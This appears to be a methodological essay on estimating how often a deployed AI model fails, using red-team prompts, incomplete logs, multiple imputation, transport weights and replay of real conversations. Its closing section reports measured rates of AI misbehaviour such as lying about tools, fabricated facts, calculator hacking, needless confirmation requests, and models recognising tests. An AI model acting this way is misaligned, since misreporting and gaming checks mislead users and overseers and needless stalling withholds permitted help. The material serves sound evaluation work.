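In the earlier three-topic test, the weighted estimate was 1.275%. If half of the 300 health prompts lack a language label for reasons unrelated to how the model replied, dropping them also removes about half of the 15 health failures, so the health failure rate stays at about 5%. Each remaining health prompt then gets about twice as much weight relative to prompts on other topics, and the estimate is still 1.275% on average, though less precise.

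Now suppose the testers labeled every failure but only half of the passes. Dropping the unlabeled prompts removes only passes, so the failure rate rises from 1% to 2.0% for everyday prompts, from 5% to 9.5% for health and from 20% to 33.3% for dangerous topics. The weighted estimate becomes 2.48%, nearly double the right answer.

In *Validity of Complete Case Analysis Depends on the Target Population*, Webster-Clark and Ross (2024) ran 2,000 simulations of 100,000 patients each and blanked out one of three covariates for some of the untreated patients. They then used only the complete rows to estimate the treatment's effect, both for the treated patients and for all patients.

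When the target is the treated patients, the untreated patients are like red-team prompts because the analyst reweights them to match the target, so their own mix of covariates doesn't matter. When the target is all patients, the untreated are part of it, so losing some of them changes the target.

| What the chance of a blank depended on | Effect on treated patients | Effect on all patients |
|---|---|---|
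| No blanks (correct value) | 0.220 | 0.180 |
| Nothing | 0.220 | 0.185 |
| The other covariates | 0.220 | 0.172 |
| The missing value itself | 0.220 | 0.174 |
| The outcome | 0.271 | 0.229 |

In a parallel simulation, Webster-Clark and Ross applied a trial's result to a separate population, and dropping incomplete trial rows again caused bias only when blanks depended on the outcome. The usual labels are misleading here, because these blanks count as "at random" if the outcome is recorded, while blanks that depend on the missing value, which did no harm, are "not at random", supposedly the worst case. The bias from dropping incomplete prompts in the evaluation sample depends on whether prompts with and without blanks fail equally often once their covariates match.

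Unfortunately, this helps least with missing fields in deployment logs, which is where AI developers most need help. The simulated target population had complete records, and Webster-Clark and Ross point out that a trial may well have more missing covariate data than, say, an insurance database. In AI evaluation, the logs usually have more gaps than the red-team data, because a red team controls its own forms and can go back and fill them in.

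Dropping log rows changes which users the estimate describes. Suppose a log has 10,000 rows with the usual mix of 9,500 everyday, 450 health and 50 dangerous messages. The user's age is missing for 10% of the everyday messages and half of the health and dangerous ones, perhaps because people who ask about sensitive subjects share less about themselves. Dropping those rows leaves 8,550 everyday, 225 health and 25 dangerous messages. If age does not affect failure, the correct failure rate is still 1.275%, but the estimate falls to 1.16%. The expected number of dangerous failures falls much more, by 43%.

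In this example, whether a user's age is missing depends only on topic, which the log records, so the ages are missing at random. Multiple imputation would keep all 10,000 rows and restore the mix of topics. If users withheld their ages because of how old they were, standard imputation would keep the rows but could still get the mix of ages wrong.

### A field that only one source records

Outside evaluators are especially likely to find that a whole field is absent, because they can't choose what a provider shares. The analyst could drop the field and weight on the ones that both sources have. Colnet and colleagues worked out the resulting bias for the difference between two treatments, which corresponds to the gap between two models' failure rates:

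bias = −δ × (shift in the absent field − the part of that shift that the shared fields predict).

Here δ is how much the gap changes when the field rises by one unit, and the shift is the field's average among users minus its average in the test.

Suppose a provider shares logs without turn numbers. The red team's prompts come at turn 2 on average and users' messages at turn 6, and each extra turn widens the gap between models A and B by 0.2 percentage points. Weighting by topic corrects for one of the four turns of difference, because users favor topics that lead to longer conversations. The other three turns remain uncorrected, so the bias is −0.2 × 3, or −0.6 points. If the estimated gap is 1 point, the true gap is 1.6.

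Using the red-team data to predict turn number from topic, then filling in the logs with the predictions, won't remove the bias. The filled-in values would average 3 instead of 6, and the bias would again be −0.6 points. Colnet and colleagues prove that even the best possible linear imputation leaves the same bias as dropping the field, whichever source lacks it. In their simulations, it didn't reduce the variance either. Multiple imputation, which draws several values around each prediction, wouldn't help in this example because the draws would also average 3.

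In the same simulations, the true effect was 50, and the unadjusted trial gave about 44. Colnet and colleagues left out a field that changed the effect and differed between the sources. A closely related shared field could make up for most of the loss. The bias was −8.3 when the correlation between the two fields was 0.05, −6.3 at 0.5 and −0.8 at 0.95.

A proxy for a missing field can reduce the bias if both the red-team data and the logs include it. Suppose the proxy equals the missing field plus random noise, and the missing field is unrelated to the fields both sources share. Then the fraction of the bias that remains is the noise variance divided by the proxy's total variance. Half the bias remains if the noise variance equals the field's variance, and a fifth remains if it is a quarter of the field's variance. An age guessed from writing style might leave more bias than this, because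 its errors are unlikely to be purely random.

When there is no good proxy for the missing field, Colnet and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis, as for violations of exchangeability. How much the analyst has to assume depends on where the field is missing.

| Where the field exists | What the analyst has to assume |
|---|---|
| Red-team data only | Its average among users |
| Logs only | Its average in the test, and how much it changes the gap between models |
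| Neither | How much its average differs between the sources, how much it changes the gap, and that it is unrelated to the shared fields |

They tried this on data from a Tennessee experiment in which smaller classes raised the grades of 4,218 children by 12.8 points on average. They drew a deliberately skewed trial of 563 children, in which the effect was only 4.85 points. Carrying that result over to a random sample of the children gave an estimate of 13.05 points with every field, but 5.87 without the school's neighborhood type.

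They then treated the neighborhood field as missing only from the target sample. Using a plausible range for its average, they estimated effects between 9.5 and 16.7 points, which includes the right answer. When they treated the field as missing only from the trial, they estimated a bias of −6.4 points, against a true bias of −7.08. This second estimate assumes that an expert correctly guesses how far the field shifted.

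The mathematics also assumes a continuous outcome, normally distributed covariates, a linear effect and the same correlations between fields in both sources. Red-team failures are yes-or-no and many log fields are categories, so for red-team data the formula is a rough guide to the size and direction of the bias. In the classroom example, a statistical test rejected the assumption about correlations, but the answers were still close. I would worry about that assumption more in red teaming.

 

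In another simulation, the bias formula gave wrong results when the missing field's relationship to a closely related shared field differed between the sources, but differences among the other fields caused no problem. Red teams may well create the harmful kind of difference. For example, if testers write long conversations mainly about dangerous topics, while users' long conversations are mostly about homework, the relationship between topic and length could even reverse.

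### Bounds for a field that only the logs record

Sometimes a developer wants to know how often the model fails for a particular group of users, but only the logs identify the group. Yamin, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for Missing Covariates in Heterogeneous Treatment Estimation*, derive limits from the fact that the groups' failure rates have to average out to the overall one. If f is the failure rate for a topic and p is the group's share of messages on that topic, then

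max{0, (f − (1 − p)) / p} ≤ the group's failure rate ≤ min{1, f / p}.

The upper limit is the group's failure rate if all the failures came from that group. Suppose the model fails on 5% of health prompts and users over 55 send 40% of health messages. Their failure rate is then between 0% and 12.5%. For a group that sends 2% of health messages, the limits are 0% and 100%, so they don't narrow the range at all.

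The limits tighten if the developer assumes that no group's failure rate differs from the topic's average by more than some amount δ. If δ is 2 points, a group that sends 80% of health messages must have a failure rate between 4.5% and 5.5%. To choose δ, Yamin and colleagues hide fields that the study does have and measure how much difference those fields make.

The researchers tested the method on the difference between two treatments. In simulated data, ordinary 95% confidence intervals that ignored the new fields contained 43.7% of the true effects, while the bounds contained about 98%. In a real trial of a licorice gargle for throat pain after surgery, the researchers hid whether patients had coughed when the breathing tube came out. The true effects in that trial are unknown, so they used estimated effects instead. The ordinary intervals contained about 50% of these, and the bounds about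 95%.

These bounds describe groups and can't correct the overall failure rate. They assume that, among messages with the same shared fields, the new field has the same distribution in both sources. If red-team health prompts have the same age mix as users' health messages, leaving out age doesn't bias the overall rate. If the age mixes differ, both the overall rate and the bounds may be wrong. The assumption is also hard to interpret for prompts that testers invented, because those prompts may have no user age.

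### Conversations that never reach the logs

Besides users who opt out of training, Williams and colleagues excluded Temporary Chats, employee traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (which other companies use to build on OpenAI's models) and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent). Conversations with file attachments were also missing because the processing pipeline couldn't handle them.

The remaining logs contain saved ChatGPT conversations without attachments, mostly from personal accounts whose owners haven't opted out. Williams and colleagues say their estimates best represent this traffic. They also checked their forecasts against production rates from the same traffic, so even a perfect match wouldn't show how accurate the forecasts are for other traffic.

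The excluded conversations could well have different failure rates. People may choose a Temporary Chat because the subject is sensitive, and an attached document can contain instructions that the user never typed. OpenAI may keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, even though the chat never enters the research logs.

The Signals statistics also exclude users who say they are under 18, deleted conversations, and deactivated or banned accounts, according to OpenAI's methodology page. A United Nations University summary of the study behind the statistics adds people who use ChatGPT without logging in. Excluding banned accounts probably removes many of the users who send dangerous requests. If that halved the dangerous share of the three-topic log from 0.5% to 0.25%, with everyday messages making up the difference, the overall estimate would fall only from 1.275%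 to 1.23%, but the expected number of dangerous failures would halve.

A provider can omit conversations without harm if it does so at random and knows the rate. The Signals sample has 100,000 messages a month, drawn from a larger table whose sampling rate varies over time. OpenAI corrects for this by weighting each day's messages to match that day's true share of the month's traffic, and no weight exceeds 1.5. Users choose whether to opt out, so no known sampling rate can correct for the conversations missing for that reason. A provider could weight the remaining logs to match total traffic by plan and country, but people who opt out may still differ from others on the same plan in the same country.

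A developer can instead limit the claim to the traffic that the logs cover, then check how much the remaining traffic could change the result, as with messages that have no counterpart in the test. Suppose the logs exclude 30% of messages and the estimated failure rate for the other 70% is 1.275%. If the excluded messages fail twice as often, the overall rate is 1.66%. If they fail more than about 2.9 times as often, the overall rate exceeds a release limit of 2%.

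## Combining multiple imputation with transport weights

Most classifiers need a value in every field, so an analyst has to handle missing values before estimating transport weights. Filling each blank only once would treat guesses as observed data, so the analyst uses multiple imputation to create several completed datasets and repeats the whole weighting calculation on each.

### The algorithm

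1. Stack the red-team prompts and the log rows in one table, with the source indicator S. The grade Y stays empty in every log row.
2. Fill the blank covariates M times, which gives M completed tables. Each time, draw new parameters for the imputation model first, then draw the missing values.
3. In each table, fit the classifier for S and convert its probabilities into transport weights. Check the average weight, the balance and the effective sample size table by table, because averaging can hide one bad filling.
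4. In each table, calculate the failure rate R̂ₖ, by normalized weighting or a doubly robust estimator, and its variance Vₖ.
5. Pool the M results with Rubin's rules, named after the statistician Donald Rubin.

Leyrat, Seaman and colleagues (2017), in *Propensity score analysis with partially observed covariates*, give the rules in this form:

R̄ = (1/M) Σ R̂ₖ

T = V̄ + (1 + 1/M) B, where B = Σ (R̂ₖ − R̄)² / (M − 1).

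R̄ is the pooled estimate and T is its variance. V̄, the average of the Vₖ, is the uncertainty that would remain with no blanks. B measures how much the estimate varies across fillings, and the 1/M accounts for the finite number of fillings.

Rubin's rules assume that the estimates are roughly normally distributed. Leyrat and colleagues therefore pooled risk ratios on the log scale. For the same reason, pooling the log odds of failure is probably better when the failure rate is close to zero, provided that every table has at least one failure.

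### Five hundred messages, three hundred without text

Suppose the log has 500 messages on dangerous topics. The provider has deleted the text of 300 of them but kept the topic labels. The wording classifier can label only the other 200, and it flags 4 of those as adversarial. In the red-team set, 540 of 600 dangerous prompts are adversarial. With the earlier failure rates of 22% for adversarial wording and 2% for plain wording,

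users' failure rate = 2% + 20% × (adversarial share of users' messages).

| Source of the 300 missing flags | Adversarial messages among the 500 | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 labeled log rows | 10 | 2.4% |
| All 800 labeled rows, ignoring source | 208 | 10.3% |

In the second row, the imputation model is fitted to 800 messages, 544 of them adversarial, and labels 68% of the blanks, or 204 messages, as adversarial. Imputing at this rate means assuming that the users behind the deleted messages write much more like red teamers than like other users.

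The margin of error doesn't show how much the estimate depends on these 300 rows. When the analyst fills the blanks from the log, the standard error within each table is about 1.78 percentage points, nearly all of it because the red team wrote only 60 plain prompts. The estimate varies by only about 0.15 points between tables. With 20 fillings, the total variance is T = 1.78² + 1.05 × 0.15², so losing the text of 60% of the messages adds almost nothing to the pooled standard error, which is still 1.78 points. But the between-table variance, B, measures only the uncertainty that remains if the flags are missing at random, and the deleted messages could be very different from the rest.

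Even that small B depends on drawing new parameters in step 2. Four out of 200, or 2%, is a rough estimate, and the true share could easily be 1% or 3%. An analyst who filled in the blanks using exactly 2% every time would make B about 60% too small.

### Why to pool failure rates and not probabilities

Leyrat and colleagues compared ways of combining the M tables on simulated medical studies of 2,000 patients, with 5,000 data sets per scenario. Running the weighted analysis on each table and pooling the final estimates was the only approach that was unbiased in all eight main scenarios. Averaging the classifier's probabilities over the tables and then running one weighted analysis left some bias, as did averaging the parameters of the model behind those probabilities. When about 60% of the values were missing in each of two covariates, only pooling the final estimates worked well.

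Nguyen and Stuart (2023) explain in *Multiple imputation for propensity score analysis with covariates missing at random* that if the imputation model is correct, each completed table follows the same joint distribution as the real data. Any method that would give the right answer on complete data, including outcome models and doubly robust estimators, therefore also works on each completed table. They found an error in Leyrat and colleagues' proof, but the error doesn't affect the recommendation. Their own argument applies to large samples with many imputations and doesn't cover the variance.

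Averaging the classifier's probabilities before converting them to a weight can produce a badly wrong weight for a red-team prompt with a blank flag. In the example, a dangerous prompt gets a weight of 0.022 if it is adversarial and 9.8 if it is plain. If half the imputations make it adversarial, the average weight is 4.9. The classifier's probability that the prompt comes from the red team is 98.2% if it is adversarial and 10.9% if it is plain. These probabilities average 54.5%, which converts to a weight of only 1.0. Nguyen and Stuart show that averaging the weights themselves is valid for a weighted estimate, although they still recommend pooling the final estimates.

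The shortcut does less damage when only the log rows have blanks. Each red-team prompt then has the same covariates in every table, so its M probabilities all estimate the same number.

Cook, Foot and colleagues (2023) used the shortcut in *Estimating the impact of stimulant use on initiation of buprenorphine*. They averaged probabilities over 10 imputed data sets when they carried results from 673 participants in two addiction trials to three other populations. Only 6% of trial records and 2% to 9% of records in the target populations had missing covariates, so the shortcut probably made little difference.

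### Which variables the imputation model needs

The imputation model should contain every variable that the later analysis uses, including the outcome, which is the grade for red-team rows. Leyrat and colleagues found strong bias whenever they imputed covariates without the outcome, even when the outcome had no effect on which values were missing.

Suppose the red team loses half of its 600 wording flags at random. The affected prompts include 60 failures and 240 passes. If the imputation model ignores the grade, it labels 10% of each group as plain, which adds 30 plain prompts, including 6 failures. The 30 prompts already labeled plain include about 0.6 failures, so the failure rate on plain prompts appears to be 11% instead of 2%. Nearly all of users' dangerous messages are plain, so the estimated failure rate rises from 2.4% to 11.2%. An imputation model that includes the grade would reflect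 the fact that 99% of failures in the red-team set are adversarial.

If the analyst imputes the whole stacked table at once, the software will also fill in grades for the log rows. These grades come entirely from patterns in the red-team data and add no information about users, so the analyst should discard them before estimating the failure rate.

Ling, Montez-Rath and colleagues (2022), in *Application of Multiple Imputation When Using Propensity Score Methods*, tested which variables to include when applying a trial's results to a larger population. In each of 1,000 simulations, 500 of 10,000 people joined the trial, and three covariates affected who joined. The treatment effect averaged −1.00 in the whole population and −2.57 in the trial. One covariate was missing for the 30% of people outside the trial who had the highest combined values of the other two.

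The table shows the results when the trial's own records were complete. The standard error measures how much the estimate varied across simulations. Mean squared error combines this variation with the bias.

| Method | Bias | Standard error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full data, nothing missing | −0.072 | 0.581 | 0.342 |
| Drop incomplete rows | 0.471 | 1.341 | 2.018 |
| Impute from covariates, non-trial rows only | 0.000 | 0.300 | 0.088 |
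| Impute from covariates, all rows, ignoring source | −0.624 | 0.260 | 0.456 |
| Impute from covariates, source, treatment and outcome | −0.077 | 0.568 | 0.329 |
| The same with interactions, imputed directly | −0.062 | 0.581 | 0.341 |
| The same with interactions, calculated from imputed values | −0.064 | 0.580 | 0.340 |

Ignoring the source left about 40% of the trial's original error. In this simulation, the third covariate was missing for everyone outside the trial who had high values of the other two. The only complete records from similar people came from the trial, so the imputed values were probably too similar to those of trial participants. The same thing happens when the flags of deleted messages are imputed from red-team prompts.

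Ling and colleagues recommend including source, treatment and outcome in the imputation model without interactions, which did about as well as the more complicated models. Its bias was still small (−0.030) when 30% of the trial's values were missing. In an AI evaluation, "treatment" is the model that wrote the reply, so a developer testing only one model can leave it out. If several models answered the same prompts, each model's grade can have its own column.

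Ling and colleagues recommend against imputing from non-trial rows alone, although this method had no bias and the lowest mean squared error. They object that it can't fill gaps in the trial's own data and that its estimates varied less than those from the full data. The second objection seems weak against an unbiased method, and in most of their other simulations the method's standard error was also about right. For a developer with complete red-team records and a log with missing fields, filling the log from its own rows looks like a good choice.

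A common formula for the standard error gave values that were too small after the recommended imputation, so Ling and colleagues suggest bootstrap methods, which repeat the analysis on resampled data. In simulations with a target population of 100,000, even the best imputation model couldn't reproduce the full-data result. They suspect that the target was too large relative to the trial. The imbalance would be far greater with a million log rows and 1,000 red-team prompts. An analyst could stack a random sample of the log instead, but Ling and colleagues didn't test whether that helps.

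They also tried the methods on a 245-patient trial of more frequent dialysis, carrying its results to 446,976 patients across the US. Less than 2% of the data were missing, and the imputation models gave similar answers. In the trial, the hazard ratio for death or heart enlargement, one of the main outcomes, was 0.61, meaning a lower rate with more frequent dialysis. With the recommended method, the transported ratio was 0.64, but its 95% interval ran from 0.54 to 1.27. The result was too imprecise to show a benefit, even with almost no missing data.

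### Separate or joint imputation

Ling and colleagues always imputed the two sources together. They note that separate imputation might work better when the sources are very different, as red-team prompts and logs usually are. Mayer and Josse (2023), in *Generalizing treatment effects with incomplete covariates*, compared three strategies.

| Strategy | Rows used to fill a blank in the logs | Does it use the outcome to fill trial blanks? |
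|---|---|---|
| Separate imputation | Log rows only | Yes |
| Joint, ignoring source | Both sources | No |
| Joint, with source as a variable | Both sources, but averages can differ | No |

Imputing the two sources separately produces M versions of each. Mayer and Josse combine every version of one with every version of the other, so ten versions of each source give 100 combined tables.

The simulated trials each had 1,000 people and four correlated covariates, with 20% of each covariate's values missing. Of the three strategies, joint imputation with source as a variable came closest to the right answer when values were missing completely at random or at random. All three failed when values were missing not at random.

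After imputation, weighting alone was biased even in some settings that met all its assumptions. When values were missing at random, it was biased with every imputation strategy. Mayer and Josse attribute this to the small samples and the small number of fillings (5 to 10). They report that the bias shrank when they increased both, but that going from 10 to 50 fillings didn't improve the final result, so sample size is probably the main reason. They prefer joint imputation with source as a variable, followed by calibration weighting.

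The confidence intervals were also too narrow. In a preliminary test with values missing at random, 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true effect only 84% of the time with ordinary weighting and 89% with calibration weighting. Leyrat and colleagues found coverage close to 95% with Rubin's rules, but they were comparing treatment groups within a single study. For a transported failure rate, it is safer to expect the lower coverage.

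The success of joint imputation may not carry over to red-team data. Mayer and Josse drew their trial participants from the target population, and in their simpler simulations this selection changed the covariates' averages but hardly affected how the covariates related to each other. A source variable can correct for different averages, but not for a reversed relationship, such as the earlier one between topic and conversation length. To handle that, the analyst would have to let every relationship in the model differ by source, which amounts to separate imputation.

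An imputation model that leaves out a difference between groups can nearly erase that difference in the imputed data. *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting* (Seaman, White and colleagues, 2012) used British data on people born in one week of 1958 to relate conditions at birth to blood glucose at age 45. Among people with measured glucose, the log odds ratio for high glucose associated with having an overweight mother was 0.57 in the disadvantaged group and −0.17 in the advantaged group. Among people with imputed glucose, the figures were 0.15 and 0.18, because the imputation model had no term for the difference between the groups.

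Seaman and colleagues propose imputing isolated gaps and using weights to account for people who lack whole blocks of data. An analyst could do the same with logs by filling in a missing language or account type, dropping rows that have lost nearly everything, and giving more weight to similar rows that remain. In one simulation where the true value was 1, imputing everything with a faulty model gave 0.39, while using that model only for isolated gaps and weights for the rest gave 0.78. With correct models, both approaches were unbiased, and imputing everything was more precise. Seaman and colleagues proved that Rubin's variance formula works for the combined method in one case, linear regression with imputed outcomes. In their simulations, it was also about right in other cases, including yes-or-no outcomes.

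Careful imputation can still lead to an implausible transported result. In *Sensitivity Analysis when Generalizing Causal Effects from Multiple Studies* (2025), researchers imputed each missing covariate value once, separately within each study, then weighted 14 studies of secondhand smoke in pregnancy to match another study's participants. The weighted estimate was a 455-gram loss in birth weight. The researchers could see the problem only because the target study had its own outcome data, which gave a loss of 45 grams, and the two confidence intervals didn't overlap. They suspected that the studies differed in ways no covariate recorded.

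### Treating "missing" as a category

An analyst can avoid imputation by making "missing" a value in its own right, alongside "adversarial" and "plain". Mayer and Josse do this with random forests, which can group rows with a blank together or place them with high or low values. The method doesn't require the blanks to be missing at random, but it replaces the usual assumptions with two others:

- Prompts with the same recorded values and the same pattern of blanks must fail equally often in both sources.
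- Every pattern of blanks in the logs must also occur in the red-team set.

When the simulated data met these conditions, the method had little or no bias, even with values missing not at random, but it tended to be biased when the data met the standard assumptions instead. Leyrat and colleagues tested a similar approach that fits a separate model for each pattern of missing values. It was biased in every situation they considered, sometimes more so than dropping the incomplete rows.

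Mayer and Josse also applied the forest method to a trial of a drug for bleeding and a French trauma registry. The trial had almost no missing values and the registry had many, so the forest could separate the two sources almost perfectly. This made the two groups of patients appear to barely overlap, although medical experts and the other methods indicated that the groups were similar enough to overlap. Mayer and Josse concluded that multiple imputation suited these data better.

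Red-team data would often have the same problem. In the example, 60% of the dangerous log rows have a "missing" flag and none of the red-team prompts do, so those rows have no red-team counterparts. The analyst could create counterparts by blanking the flags on a random 60% of red-team prompts. But 90% of those prompts would still be adversarial, with a failure rate of 20%. The overall estimate would be 0.4 × 2.4% + 0.6 × 20%, or 13%. The patterns of blanks would match, but a blank would mean deleted text in the log and a probably adversarial prompt in the red-team data.

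### How different the deleted messages could be

The 2.4% estimate assumes that deleted messages are as likely to be adversarial as those that remain. An analyst can vary this assumption with delta adjustment, which *Analyses of Sensitivity to the Missing-at-Random Assumption Using Multiple Imputation* applies to missing HIV results in a tuberculosis survey. The analyst fits the imputation model as usual, then adds a fixed amount δ to the log odds before filling each blank:

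log odds of an adversarial flag = prediction from the labeled rows + δ.

When δ is 0, the flags are missing at random. A positive δ means that deleted messages are more often adversarial than labeled messages with the same recorded fields.

| Adversarial share of the 300 deleted messages | δ | Users' failure rate on dangerous topics |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 2.2% |
| 2% | 0 | 2.4% |
| 10% | 1.69 | 3.4% |
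| 23.7% | 2.72 | 5.0% |
| 100% | ∞ | 14.2% |

The extremes, 2.2% and 14.2%, don't depend on any assumption about the deleted messages. They do assume that the failure rates of 22% and 2% are exact, so they don't include sampling error in those rates.

If the developer's limit for dangerous topics is 5%, the decision would change at δ = 2.72, the tipping point. At that value, deleted messages would be adversarial about 12 times as often as the others. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* advises judging a tipping point against a difference that matters in practice, instead of a fixed numerical threshold. The developer could ask whether any plausible reason for deletion would produce a twelvefold difference.

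Knowing why texts were deleted can also narrow the range. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* covers data where only some of the gaps depend on the missing values. Suppose the provider's records show that 240 of the 300 texts expired on a routine schedule and users deleted the other 60. If the expired texts resemble the labeled ones, only the 60 are in doubt. The failure rate is then between 2.4% and 4.8%, which is below the limit even if every text that users deleted was adversarial. Recording a code for why each text was deleted would be easy and would not reveal its contents.

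### A flag missing from every log row

Now suppose the provider has deleted all 500 texts. The stacked table still contains 600 flags, all from the red team, and imputation software will use them to fill in the log without giving a warning. The result is the same 20% the analyst would get by weighting on topic alone.

To prove this, let a be the value of the flag and x the recorded fields, which here means topic. The red-team data are the only source of information about the flag, so a log row with fields x receives the value a with probability P(a | x, S=1). The completed log therefore has

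P(x, a | S=0) = P(x | S=0) × P(a | x, S=1).

The red-team set has

P(x, a | S=1) = P(x | S=1) × P(a | x, S=1).

The transport weight is the first line divided by the second. The factor P(a | x, S=1) cancels:

w(x, a) = P(x | S=0) / P(x | S=1) = w(x).

Each prompt gets the weight it would have had without the flag, so adversarial and plain prompts on dangerous topics count equally, and the estimate stays at 20%.

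Including the grade in the imputation model makes no difference. The log's grades are also imputed from red-team data, and averaging P(a | x, y, S=1) over those grades gives P(a | x, S=1) again. A doubly robust estimator doesn't help either, because its outcome model would average over the same imputed flags. The proof applies to any kind of field and any imputation model that describes the red-team data correctly, whereas the earlier result from Colnet and colleagues covers linear imputation of normally distributed fields.

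Rubin's rules would give this estimate a standard error of about 1.7 points, although the estimate is 17.6 points too high. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) describes such errors as "strength × imbalance". Here, adversarial wording raises the failure rate by 20 points and is 88 points more common in the test, so the error is 0.20 × 0.88 = 0.176, or 17.6 points.

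Zhao and Deng (2026), in *Doubly robust target inference for generalized linear regression with completely missing covariates*, show when a completely missing field can be recovered. They note that standard methods need at least some observed values in the target population, so they don't apply directly. Their method combines weighting with imputation and works if either the weights or the imputation model is right. But it assumes that, among rows with the same outcome and recorded fields, the missing field has the same distribution in both sources. It also uses outcomes from the target population.

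The developer could supply those outcomes by grading the old model's replies in the log. Suppose the old model also fails on 22% of adversarial messages and 2% of plain ones. Among the messages on dangerous topics that it fails on, 99% of the red team's would be adversarial, compared with 18% of users', so Zhao and Deng's assumption would be badly wrong.

If the analyst drops the outcome from that assumption, it becomes P(a | x, S=0) = P(a | x, S=1), which means that users and red teamers use adversarial wording equally often on each topic. This would justify filling in the flag from red-team data, but it would also make the flag unnecessary, because weighting by topic alone would already account for wording.

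Assuming a range for the missing share is more useful. *Sensitivity analysis for an unobserved moderator* (2016) develops sensitivity analyses for cases where the trial records a variable that the target data lack, and the target data include no outcomes. In the example, the only missing number is the share of users' dangerous messages that are adversarial. If the developer believes this share is between 1% and 10%, the failure rate is between 2.2% and 4%. Labeling even 200 new messages before the provider deletes them would give a much better basis for that range than 600 red-team flags.

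### Prompts saved because they failed

Including the grade in the imputation model creates a new problem if the red team also used the grade to choose which prompts to keep. Suppose a team tries 10,000 dangerous prompts, half of them adversarial, and keeps every failure but only a random 5% of passes.

| Prompt and result | Tried | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, failed | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Adversarial, passed | 3,900 | 195 |
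| Plain, failed | 100 | 100 |
| Plain, passed | 4,900 | 245 |

Suppose also that half of users' dangerous messages are adversarial, so that the team's original prompts would fairly represent users' wording. The true failure rate among users is then 12%.

The filter doesn't harm the imputation of blanks in the red-team set as long as the imputation model includes the grade, because 92% of failures and 44% of passes are adversarial both before and after filtering.

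The log rows have no grades and, in this case, no flags. The software assigns grades using the saved set's failure rate of 73%, then assigns flags based on those grades. As a result, it flags 79% of the log rows as adversarial (0.73 × 92% + 0.27 × 44%), when the correct share is 50%. An analyst who knows about the filter can count each saved pass 20 times when calculating the failure rate. That restores the failure rates of 22% for adversarial rows and 2% for the rest, but the log still has too many adversarial flags, so the estimate is 0.79 × 22% + 0.21 × 2%, or 17.8%.

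Seaman and colleagues explain that an imputation model fitted to a selected sample describes that sample, so it has to include the selection weights or the variables that determine them. *Evaluation of multiple imputation approaches for handling missing covariate information* discusses a similar medical design, in which researchers keep all the patients with a disease and only some of the others. Including the outcome in the imputation model may be enough in that design, because the weight depends only on the outcome. With red-team data, including the outcome works for the prompts but not for log rows, whose grades are themselves imputed.

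The analyst therefore has to apply the weight of 20 both when fitting the imputation model and when calculating the failure rate. The imputed share of adversarial messages then returns to 50% and the estimate to 12%. If some log rows have flags, the analyst can impute the missing flags from those rows alone, so the red team's filter doesn't affect the imputed values.

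## Replaying real conversations and sampling with known probabilities

If the provider has kept the text of users' messages, a developer can run the new model on them and grade its replies instead of extrapolating from red-team prompts.

### Deployment simulation, step by step

Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation and divide it into five steps.

1. Draw users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and discard everything after it.
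2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close to the real product as possible.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the list of categories and the grader's instructions, then record the failure rate in each category as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to the new model's real replies and compare the results with the forecast.

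The forecast is a simple proportion, because every message has the same chance of selection and so the same weight. For the period the log covers, exchangeability and overlap hold by design.

The method still assumes that future messages will resemble past ones. Williams and colleagues list several things that could make them differ, including new applications, world events, new third-party tools, changes in privacy settings and the seasons. A developer who can predict a change can reweight the logged messages to match it. If homework makes up 10% of messages in August and the developer expects 30% in September, each homework message should count three times and every other message 0.78 times. These are transport weights again, but they compare two periods of real use, so exchangeability is much more plausible than for red-team prompts. The weights can't account for a new tool, because no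 logged conversation contains it.

The simulation also covers only one reply at a time, and the earlier replies come from the old model. If the old model refused a request and the user rephrased it, the new model receives the rephrased version, even though it might have complied with the original. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

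Replay largely avoids models detecting that they are being tested. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones.

### How accurate the forecasts were

About 700,000 of the study's 1.3 million conversations came from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 came from each of the three models before it. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehavior over three releases, which gives 60 forecasts. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the rates after release, on a log scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5.

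The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because some categories are more than 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that ranks them roughly right will score well. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the forecasts have a log-scale correlation of about 0.88 with the actual rates, and reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87. A correlation is also unaffected by constant errors, and these forecasts were about a third too low on average.

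The table shows seven of the 20 categories, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
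| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the forecasts would beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2, but the results didn't support it. Their score measures how surprising the observed number of failures would be if the forecast were right. The forecasts scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). Common categories dominate this average, and the losses on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed the large gain on lying about tools.

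Simulation did better where the rate changed more. The forecast was closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. Part of this pattern is inevitable, because the old rate is hard to beat when little has changed. But the old rate can never predict a large change, which is mostly what a developer deciding on a release wants to know about.

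A developer could try to combine the two sources by multiplying the previous model's actual rate by the ratio of the new simulated rate to the old one. For harassment, the simulated rate went from 37.6 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Applying that ratio to GPT-5.2's actual rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4, much closer to the actual 63.4 than the original forecast was. But the same adjustment makes the forecasts for sexual content and non-violent wrongdoing worse, so it needs testing on more releases.

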